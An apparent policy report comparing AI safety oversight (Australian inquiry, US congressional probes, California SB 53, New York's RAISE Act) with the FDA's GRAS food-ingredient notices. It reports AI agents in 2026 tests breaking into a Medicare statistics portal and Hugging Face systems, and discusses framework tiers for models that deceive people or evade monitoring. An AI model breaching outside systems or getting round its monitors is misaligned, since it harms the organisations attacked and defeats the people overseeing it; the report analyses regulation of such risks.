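Legislatures can disallow some standards that began as industry drafts. Under Australia's Online Safety Act, industry groups write codes for handling illegal material, and a regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, decides whether to register them. In 2023 she refused two drafts because she found their safeguards too weak, and wrote binding standards instead. Either house of Parliament could have disallowed those standards. This is a real check because governments often lack a majority in the Australian Senate. But disallowance only removes text, so a parliament that wants a stronger rule still has to pass one or persuade the regulator to write it.

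### What the Australian hearing obtained

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved non-public data, although OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. The company's security staff had documented the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). They told the government on 10 September by emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public.

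On 6 October a parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that Altman declined to appear and sent the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had made a mistake by waiting to understand the facts before contacting anyone.

He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This is probably the most useful thing the committee learned, because a law requiring only victims to report AI break-ins would have missed this one. The duty to report therefore has to fall on the developer. Kwon said OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting.

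He told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in a way they shouldn't. This had allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Definite claims like these about a company's present conduct can support a deception case. But parliamentary privilege generally stops Australian courts from using evidence given to parliament against a witness, so a regulator would need OpenAI to make the same claims somewhere else.

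The committee had no power to fine OpenAI, order changes to its tests or make it report future breaches. It could recommend a law, and the government may introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The government is separately considering whether the hack broke existing law.

Parliament could press ministers harder. In November the minister responsible for Services Australia, which operates Medicare, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. They show that the agency took nearly 36 hours to notice OpenAI's email, and that nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about the breach. Mandatory reporting would therefore do little good unless someone in government is responsible for reading the reports promptly.

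### What Hawley's probe obtained

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. He sent Altman 16 questions to answer by 1 October. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that he asked why OpenAI had continued its tests after seeing signs of rogue activity. He also asked for a list of every incident since the company's founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) adds that he sought detailed internal communications.

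These were sensible things to ask for, because the independent account of the attack left them open. Researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at events between 7 and 13 July. They did not determine when OpenAI learned what its agents were doing, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). Hawley also complained that the researchers couldn't query the model involved in 95% of the attack activity.

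But nobody has to answer a senator's letter. An OpenAI spokesperson responded to press inquiries by pointing to the report the company had already published, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI may have given Hawley more in private, but as far as the public record shows, it has not answered the 16 questions and he has not issued a subpoena.

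Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, the day before the deadline. METR's president, Chris Painter, urged companies and the government to publish more about what models can do, how well safeguards work and what goes wrong. Hawley argued that AI developers should be liable for harm, as other manufacturers are. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

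House members had already sent their own letter, in which Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, led dozens of them in demanding information about the attack by 24 August. OpenAI replied a week late and referred him to a conference presentation, a blog post and the outside researchers' work. Casar (2026) called this "insufficient" because the company had not released the logs he wanted, but he also wrote that the reply revealed significant security errors. The letter therefore produced some information, though OpenAI chose what to disclose. Casar's party was in the minority and could not call a hearing. According to the headline of Stanciuc (2026), *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, only Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, could get AI executives under oath.

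A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, and a witness who defies it risks prosecution for contempt. Issuing one requires enough support on the committee, which can disappear after an election. In January 2027 the Democrat Maggie Hassan will take over the full Senate committee to which Hawley's subcommittee belongs. She plans an early hearing on AI risks, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026), but she does not have to continue his investigation.

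An agency can act on what its inquiry finds. In October the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency wanted documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing. If those documents show that a company misled its customers, the FTC can bring a case itself. Hawley could obtain the same documents and find that OpenAI had ignored its own safety rules, but he could not make the company follow them. He would have to persuade both houses to pass a law and the president to sign it, or give the evidence to somebody who can sue.

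## California and New York: laws that bind developers to the safety frameworks they write

Hawley could not make OpenAI follow its own safety rules because no federal law requires the company to follow them. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from 1 January 2027. Under both laws, the company still decides what its framework contains.

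SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed in 2024. Newsom then asked a group of experts to advise him, and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, based SB 53 on their recommendations. A California State Assembly committee's analysis described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

### Who SB 53 covers and what a framework must address

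The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards that total. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The Act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control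 of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside evaluators, security for unreleased models, and the response to serious incidents. It must also describe how the company manages risks from models it uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

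The Act sets no threshold of its own and doesn't specify how strong the safeguards must be. A developer would break the law if its framework left out internal use, but probably not if the framework described a weak approach to it.

### Duties, deadlines and penalties

Apart from the duty to comply with its own framework, a large developer has several duties to publish or report information.

| What the developer must do | Deadline | Who receives the information |
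|---|---|---|
| Publish a material change to its framework, with a justification | Within 30 days of the change | The public |
| Publish a transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | By the time of release | The public |
| Summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | California's Office of Emergency Services |
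| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Disclose an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours of discovering the risk | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

The developer must also review its framework at least once a year and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework. The Act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

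A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it breaks its framework, misleads the public in one of these ways, or fails to publish or report what it should. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty section doesn't mention these developers.

These penalties are small for companies of this size. Even for the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The Act also doesn't define what counts as a single violation, so a court would have to decide whether a company that omitted the same assessment for three models had broken the law once or three times.

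The attorney general will often struggle to discover a breach inside a company. SB 53 partly addresses this by protecting employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a breach of the Act to the attorney general, and a company that retaliates may have to pay their legal costs. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously within the company, with monthly updates on what it has done about their reports. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

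### What the state can do when a developer weakens its framework

Suppose a developer's framework requires its strictest safeguards for any model that can complete 50% of a set of cyberattack tasks. On day 0 its executives raise the threshold to 80%. On day 15 the company releases a model that completes 60% of the tasks, without the strictest safeguards. It publishes the new framework on day 30.

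**Before day 0**, the 50% threshold binds the company. If it released the model then, the attorney general could seek a penalty, and a later change to the framework would not excuse the breach.

**Day 0.** The company doesn't have to tell the state that it has raised the threshold. The attorney general probably doesn't know about the change and has no power to object to it.

On day 15, it is unclear whether the release breaks the law. The attorney general could argue that SB 53 binds a developer to its published framework, so the 50% threshold still applies. The company could reply that the Act does not require advance notice, and that allowing 30 days to publish a change makes little sense if the change can't take effect before it is published. As far as the public record shows, no court has settled the point.

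By the time of release, the company also has to publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and the steps it took under its framework. If the company writes there that it followed the framework while the public can see only the old text, the attorney general could argue that the statement is misleading. To avoid this risk, the company would have to disclose the new threshold two weeks before the 30-day deadline.

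On day 30, the company publishes the new text and its justification. The attorney general can check that it has published both and that the framework still addresses all ten subjects. He could seek a penalty if the company had published nothing by the deadline, or if it had justified the change with test results it knew to be false. But if it honestly wrote that its competitors use higher thresholds, he could not reject the change just because he found that reason weak.

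After day 30, the attorney general can enforce the 80% threshold but cannot restore the old one. A model that completed 85% of the tasks would need the strictest safeguards, while one that completed 60% would not.

Of the six powers a reviewer can hold, SB 53 gives the state notice of a framework and the power to punish a breach of it, but no power to object to, approve or modify its terms. Notice of a change to the framework can arrive after the change has taken effect. The toy statute, by contrast, gives the Consumer Product Safety Commission advance notice and a chance to object.

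### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

In September 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The dispute concerns risk assessments the group says OpenAI should have published (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company names as its framework under SB 53, covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes three tiers of increasing capability for every category except harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory.

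The tiers for loss of control are based on how independently a model can work and how well it can deceive people. A Tier 1 model can reliably complete complex tasks but deceives people only in narrow situations where someone has heavily prompted it to. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection across various tests, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At Tier 3, people can no longer reliably tell through monitoring whether the model is evading human control.

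According to Nolan and Forlini, OpenAI has not assigned a tier in any category to the major models it has released since May. They looked at GPT-5.6 preview (June), GPT-5.6 (July), and GPT-6 Astra (September). The system cards, which are the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its models, have no sections matching the four categories.

OpenAI instead assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework. It rated Astra's cyber risk "critical", the framework's highest level. But the Midas Project points out that the framework has no assessment for loss of control, the risk that the summer's break-ins had made most pressing.

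OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how it manages the most serious risks, while the newer framework explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. It also pointed to the findings it publishes in its system cards and safety frameworks.

That reply doesn't fully answer the allegation, because SB 53 binds OpenAI to the framework it named for the purpose, even if it considers another document more important. However, missing tiers may not be enough to prove the Midas Project's case. OpenAI writes that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publishes "details of these assessments" when it launches a model, but it does not expressly promise to publish a tier for every model in every category.

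The allegation is weak for harmful manipulation because OpenAI has defined no tiers to report. It is also fairly weak for cyber offence, because a "critical" rating under the Preparedness Framework describes much the same abilities as Tier 3 in the newer framework, so a reader can infer Astra's tier.

Loss of control is a bigger problem for OpenAI. The company writes in its framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk. SB 53 also requires OpenAI to summarise, in its transparency report for a new model, the assessments it made under the framework and their results. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, it had to publish a summary. If it skipped the assessment, it needs to explain how that was consistent with its framework.

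OpenAI could argue that it covered the subject under other headings, or that it had called most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. Its safety overview of Astra reports other safety tests, including one in which Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when working as an agent. But a model's response to harmful requests is poor evidence of whether it could evade its monitors.

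In February, the Midas Project had made a different allegation, about safeguards under the Preparedness Framework for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said the framework required the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed this model lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report.

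Without SB 53, OpenAI could settle such an ambiguity by announcing what it had meant. The Act lets a court decide what the framework required when the company released the model. But the Midas Project cannot sue, so in practice OpenAI's interpretation stands until the attorney general challenges it.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the summer's break-ins

California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The reason probably lies in how the Act defines a critical safety incident. Four kinds of event qualify:

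- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

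The attack involved a serious loss of control, but there are no reports of deaths or injuries and no sign that it caused $1 billion in damage. The remaining ground on which it might qualify is deception. The Act excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it, but that exclusion might not apply because OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities. The state would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, rather than just exploiting weak controls, and that this demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. The state could argue that the attack qualified, but a company reading the definition could reasonably have concluded that it did not.

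OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would address the Hugging Face attack more directly than a definition based on deaths or billions of dollars. But an amendment would also need to make developers report what they find, because monitoring alone doesn't inform the state.

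A company can breach its framework in an incident that it does not have to report. OpenAI writes in its framework that it runs models in sandboxes "with restricted egress by default", meaning that it limits their outside connections, and that it continuously monitors the environments for its frontier models. The attorney general could argue that the July tests broke these commitments, since OpenAI's automated monitors did not run on the tests.

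OpenAI could point out that these statements appear in a section on information security, which mainly concerns protecting the company's models and data. It could add that "by default" allows exceptions and that the framework covers only some internal uses of models. A court might accept all of these arguments, so a regulator has good reason to want clear commitments before an incident.

### Enforcement so far

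Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI around the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says his office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. He based the November suit, *People v. OpenAI*, on general law. The public record shows no penalty under SB 53 against any developer and no response from Bonta to the Midas Project's allegation.

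The state may have begun with section 17200 because it allows courts to order companies to change their conduct, whereas SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. But SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws, so the state could also base a section 17200 claim on a breach of SB 53 and ask a judge to order the company to follow its framework.

Relying on one enforcer is risky, particularly in the state where much of the industry is based. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI brought $366 billion in venture capital to California in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Bonta still sued OpenAI, but a successor might be less willing to sue, and nobody else could seek SB 53's penalties.

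### New York adds an office to oversee developers

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter RAISE Act in 2025, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have found a model too dangerous to release even if the company had followed its own framework. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with legislators. The amended Act drops the ban and largely follows SB 53.

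New York kept some differences. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days if the incident poses no imminent danger to life. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The attorney general brings the cases, as in California.

The bigger difference is a new office within the Department of Financial Services, New York's banking and insurance regulator. Large developers must register with this office, so they can't wait for the state to work out that the law covers them. The office will publish annual reports, and its staff will have a continuing responsibility to read what developers send.

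The office can also make rules to implement the Act. This could matter more than the higher fines, because an agency can make a general reporting duty much more specific without waiting for the legislature. The Department of Financial Services has experience writing such rules. Its 2017 cybersecurity regulation imposed detailed duties on banks and insurers, including reporting certain incidents within 72 hours.

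The limits of the office's power under the RAISE Act are uncertain. A rule on what incident reports must contain would fit easily within a law about transparency. A rule setting one capability threshold for every developer would be much easier to challenge, since the Act leaves developers to write their own frameworks and the legislature removed the Act's ban on unreasonably risky models. The Act also doesn't expressly let the office approve or reject a framework. New York may learn about a weak framework sooner than California, but its office would still have difficulty replacing it.

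The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the two laws with Illinois's SB 315, which adds independent audits, and finds that all three focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the laws apply to developers whose models are available to users in those states, wherever the companies are based.

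### The case for trusting developers first

The experts Newsom convened after his veto set out the "trust but verify" approach behind SB 53 in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Under this approach, developers design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies check their claims.

*Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this as a response to an "evidence dilemma". If a government regulates AI too early, it may lock in rules that don't work. If it waits for better evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the technical expertise, choose their safety practices now, and it produces evidence that legislators can use to write better rules later.

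This argument is strongest where nobody knows which rule is right. Developers still disagree about how to measure whether a model could evade its monitors, and OpenAI describes most of its tiers for this risk as exploratory. If a threshold turns out to require the wrong test, a company that wants to correct it can do so much faster than a legislature.

There is also a political case for leaving out the power to reject frameworks, since legislators who insisted on it might have ended up with no law. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the more demanding state bills failed to gain traction, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act fit that pattern.

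California has limited power to check whether developers follow their frameworks. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the incident reports that developers file, but SB 53 doesn't let it inspect a company, test a model or demand the full risk assessment behind a summary. The attorney general can use his general subpoena power, but he says the subpoenas he sent OpenAI produced little.

Outsiders can verify even less, because incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents once a year. Companies can also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, though they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. This secrecy prevents independent researchers from checking much of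 the evidence that the law produces, although some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of a security failure could help an attacker.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge several of these gaps. They call SB 53 a first step and argue that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents. They also say that the choice of how detailed to make safety frameworks is important. SB 53 gives the state little control over that choice.

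The first year offers some evidence for each side. Disclosure had a real benefit, because the published framework gave the Midas Project specific commitments to compare with OpenAI's system cards, and OpenAI had to respond publicly. But the law did not require OpenAI to report the year's best-known loss-of-control incident, and months after the Midas Project's allegation, nobody outside the company could say whether OpenAI had assessed Astra for loss of control under its framework. According to Pho, Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill.

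### How far federal preemption threatens these laws

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws, and SB 53 expressly gives way where federal law preempts it. A president cannot preempt a state law by executive order alone. He needs authority from Congress, or a court has to find that the state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome". Brennen (2026) reports in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* that the order also directed the Commerce Department to explore withholding federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Six months later, the White House had given no sign of suing a state over an AI law or withholding money, the Associated Press reported in *Trump tried to block state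 AI regulations*, published by Fox 32 Chicago.

If the task force sued, it could argue that California and New York are regulating business across the country, which the Constitution reserves largely to Congress. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the affected farms were in other states. SB 53 likewise applies to companies elsewhere because they do business in California, and it treats them no worse than Californian ones.

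The order may still have discouraged some legislators. Brennen counts 29 states that passed AI laws in the first half of 2026, down from 39 in the same period of 2025. The number of laws fell less, from 121 to 109. He found no simple relationship between a state's broadband funding and whether it passed AI laws. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July despite the order.

Congress is the more serious threat to these state laws. In 2025 the Senate rejected a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. In June 2026 a 269-page draft bill in the House again proposed preemption, and members of both parties criticised it sharply. That month OpenAI also asked Congress to override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks" and replace them with a federal framework similar to Illinois's, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

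OpenAI's blueprint would require a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate the most capable models. The center could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The government would get much better information than it does under SB 53, because officials would test models themselves instead of reading a developer's summary. Two months later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. That request is consistent with wanting strong state rules to serve as a model for a federal law, but the company would also benefit from having only one regulator.

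Federal preemption could therefore strengthen or weaken supervision, depending on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. A bill that copied the duties in the state laws and added testing would protect the public better, at least if somebody enforced it, but only removing the state laws would return most developers to voluntary frameworks.

California would probably keep some power even if Congress overrode SB 53. The White House has said it does not intend to target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers, and Congress could leave section 17200 in place. The attorney general could then still sue a developer for lying about its safety framework, but not simply for failing to follow it.

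## Food ingredients: decades of safety review by notification

Under SB 53, California can read a developer's safety framework but cannot reject it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has even less power over many food ingredients. A company may decide for itself that an ingredient is "generally recognized as safe", or GRAS, and sell it without telling the agency. Companies can also notify the FDA voluntarily, and they have done so more than 1,300 times since 1998. These notices are a long record of what an agency can achieve when it can ask questions but companies don't need its approval.

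### From the company's finding to the FDA's letter

In 1958 Congress required companies to get FDA approval for food additives before selling them, but exempted substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe for their intended use. Lawyers originally understood the exemption to cover common ingredients such as vinegar and flour, according to Holland & Knight's *From Voluntary To Mandatory* (2026). Companies now also use it for new substances.

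The company makes the first decision on whether an ingredient's intended use is safe. It may rely on the opinion of its own employee, a consulting firm's employee, or a panel of experts that it or a consulting firm has hired (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023, *Out of balance*). The standard is the same as for an approved additive, a reasonable certainty that the use will cause no harm, and the data that establish safety must be public.

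The company may then send the FDA a notice explaining its reasoning. FDA staff typically ask how the company makes the substance, how much of it people will eat, and what the toxicity tests found. Companies volunteer for this partly because many food manufacturers want to see a favourable FDA letter before they buy an ingredient.

FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, an economic analysis from 2026, gives the outcomes of the 1,309 notices filed by March 2025.

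| Outcome | Notices | Effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA wrote that it had no questions | 961 | The company may sell the ingredient, though the letter is an opinion and not an approval |
| The company asked the FDA to stop evaluating the notice | 231 | The company may still sell the ingredient |
| The FDA found an insufficient basis for the company's conclusion | 23 | The letter is not itself a ban, but the FDA can take action against the ingredient |
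| The FDA was still evaluating the notice | 94 | The company may sell the ingredient in the meantime |

Companies withdrew ten notices for every one that the FDA turned down. A company that can't answer the FDA's questions has good reason to withdraw, because withdrawing avoids a public finding against its ingredient. Some companies withdraw only to collect more data and file again, so the 231 withdrawals are not a count of unsafe ingredients. But according to Holland & Knight, the FDA has complained that some products stayed on the market after it stopped evaluating them.

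### The ingredients that companies never mentioned

Nobody knows how many ingredients have reached the market without a notice. The usual estimate of 1,000 comes from a 2011 study based on interviews with people in the food industry and a review of public notices and reports. The FDA treats that figure as a minimum and assumes a maximum of 3,000. If the true number is 2,000, the midpoint, companies have notified the agency of only about 40% of the substances they cleared themselves.

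Those estimates leave out most flavourings. The flavour industry's trade association convenes an expert panel to review these. *Erratum* (2013), a correction in *Environmental Health Perspectives*, reprints the 2011 study's breakdown of the 4,646 GRAS substances then allowed in food. The industry panel had judged 2,702 of them safe, individual manufacturers 1,000, and the FDA 944.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed FDA data and interviewed a range of stakeholders for *Food Safety* (2010). The report noted that companies could make GRAS decisions without the FDA's approval or knowledge, and that a few substances once considered GRAS had later been banned. It concluded that the FDA's "oversight process does not help ensure the safety of all new GRAS determinations." *Ten years post-GAO assessment, FDA remains uninformed of potentially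 harmful GRAS substances* (2020) quotes that conclusion and argues that the FDA had since addressed only a few of GAO's criticisms.

In 2022, almost 400 people reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil dish from the company Daily Harvest. The company blamed tara flour, an ingredient made from the seeds of a South American tree. The FDA did not confirm that the flour caused the illnesses, but in 2024 it concluded that tara flour did not count as GRAS, because there was too little evidence about it and too little history of people eating it safely. If the FDA had received a notice about the flour, it could have raised those objections before anyone ate the dish.

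### Who decided that the ingredients were safe

In 2013 Tom Neltner and colleagues published a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* of 451 GRAS decisions that companies had reported to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. They recorded who made each decision and applied the Institute of Medicine's criteria for conflicts of interest. Employees of the manufacturer made 22.4% of the decisions, employees of a consulting firm selected by the manufacturer made 13.3%, and panels chosen by the manufacturer or a consulting firm made 64.3%, according to NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study*. Food Packaging Forum's *GRAS Financial conflicts of interest ubiquitous* (2013) notes that no independent third party chose the experts in any of the 451 cases.

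The same people also served on many of the panels. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews* (2013), 225 of the 290 panels included at least one member of a group of ten people, and one person sat on 128.

In 2017, the FDA published draft advice on how to convene panels with fewer conflicts of interest. Matouskova and colleagues examined 403 notices from 2015 to 2020 and found no difference between the panels before and after the advice. Seven people held 46% of the panel seats. At one consulting firm, a managing partner often sat on panels the firm had convened, a practice the FDA strongly discourages. The share of decisions made by the manufacturer's own employees averaged 30%, somewhat higher than in the earlier study. The FDA's advice was not binding, and companies that ignored it could still get a letter in which the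 agency said it had no questions.

These studies show who made the decisions, but not how often they were wrong. An expert who works regularly for the industry may still judge an ingredient correctly, and the FDA had no questions about most of the notices. Neltner also co-wrote the 2011 estimate and the 2023 study, and by 2023 he worked for the Environmental Defense Fund, which had sued the FDA over GRAS. His involvement matters more for an estimate based on interviews than for the panel figures, which anyone can check against the public notices.

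Both studies also cover only decisions that companies chose to show the FDA. A company with a weak case has more reason not to notify the agency, so the decisions no outsider has seen may well be worse.

### What an agency gains from a notice

When a company files a notice, the FDA at least knows what the substance is, how the company intends to use it and why the company thinks it is safe. If people later fall ill, investigators can start from that record. The FDA also publishes the notices. Without them, researchers could not have found that a handful of experts dominated the panels.

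The FDA can also ask questions before many people have eaten the ingredient, and a company that wants a favourable letter has to answer them. Some companies withdraw their notices instead. The FDA publishes withdrawals too, so a cautious food manufacturer can decide not to buy the ingredient. The agency can therefore influence the market without a formal power to block anything, although its influence depends on customers caring about its opinion.

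### What a notice leaves out

An agency that relies on companies to notify it can't see what they withhold. The GRAS exemption requires experts to generally agree that a substance is safe, but it is hard to see how they could agree about an ingredient that only its manufacturer and a few hired consultants know is in food. A legal duty to notify reduces the problem, but somebody still has to find the companies that ignore the duty, and a company can leave unfavorable facts out of a notice it files.

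Even an agency that knows about a danger may be slow to stop it. When a substance needs approval, the company has to prove it is safe before selling it, so delay costs the company money. With GRAS, the company is already selling, and the FDA has to build a case to make it stop. The FDA doesn't have to prove that the ingredient has hurt anyone, only that qualified experts don't generally recognise it as safe. But people keep eating the ingredient while the agency gathers this evidence and prepares to defend its conclusion in court.

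For example, the FDA had known for decades that food companies used partially hydrogenated oils, the main artificial source of trans fats. A consumer group asked the agency in 2004 to end the oils' GRAS status. The FDA did so in 2015 and gave most manufacturers until 2018 to comply. Some of that delay came from the FDA's decision to try labelling first, but the oils stayed on sale throughout. Under the toy statute, by contrast, the regulator can block a revision before it takes effect.

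An AI regulator that only receives safety frameworks would have the same difficulty as the FDA, even if every developer filed on time.

### The argument that approval would overload the agency

The main defence of GRAS is that the FDA could not review everything, and the agency's history supports this. It once tried to review GRAS substances itself, with the help of an expert committee, but abandoned the effort after only slightly more than 400, according to *Whose Burden Is It Anyway?*. It then spent years handling companies' petitions to affirm the GRAS status of their ingredients. In 1997 it proposed the simpler system of voluntary notices, which it finalised in 2016.

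Between 2015 and 2020 the FDA completed about 67 notices a year. At that pace it would need about 30 years to review 2,000 ingredients that companies have never reported to it. The pace partly reflects how many notices companies chose to file, so the FDA could probably go faster with more staff. A full approval would also take more work than a letter saying the agency has no questions. A long queue would delay harmless products and take reviewers away from risky ones.

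This is a good argument against making the FDA approve every use of vinegar, but a weaker one for letting companies keep new chemicals secret. Congress could require approval only for substances with no history of use in food, or charge companies fees to pay for the reviews.

The overload argument is also weaker for AI safety frameworks. SB 53 requires them from only a few large developers, so an agency could read them all. It might still struggle to judge them, because far fewer people know how to assess whether a model could evade its monitors than how to read a toxicity test, and many of the people who can assess evasion work for the AI companies.

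### The court challenge to voluntary notice

In 2017 the Center for Food Safety, the Environmental Defense Fund and other groups sued over the FDA's 2016 rule, arguing that the agency had unlawfully handed companies its job of keeping unsafe additives out of food. Their argument is close to the private nondelegation doctrine.

A federal judge in New York ruled for the FDA in September 2021, in *Center for Food Safety v. Becerra*. The judge held that the law did not require companies to notify the agency of their GRAS decisions, and that the agency had not given up its authority, because it could still act against a substance that wasn't GRAS. The FDA's power to intervene later was therefore enough to make the system lawful, even though the agency can't use that power on an ingredient it doesn't know about. The ruling did not decide whether the FDA could require notice.

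### The 2026 proposal to require notice

In March 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told the FDA to explore ways to stop companies from making GRAS decisions without notifying it. The agency published a proposed rule on 11 August 2026 that would require companies to notify it of these decisions unless one of seven exceptions applied. One exception would cover uses the FDA had already reviewed.

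Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026) explains that under the proposal, a company would also no longer have met its duty to notify if it withdrew its notice and the FDA stopped evaluating it. Companies would have a year to file a shorter submission, without the underlying safety data, for ingredients already on the market. The FDA would get a much better list of what is in food, but it would have to ask for the evidence afterwards.

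Under the proposed rule, the FDA still would not approve these ingredients. Companies could sell an ingredient before filing a notice and during the agency's review, which could take up to 360 days. Failing to file wouldn't by itself make the food unlawful. According to Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026), the agency would consider the failure only when choosing which substances to review. Consumer Reports' *A Regulatory Mirage* (2026) objects that the proposal keeps the system's core deficiencies because it requires no safety evaluation before sale.

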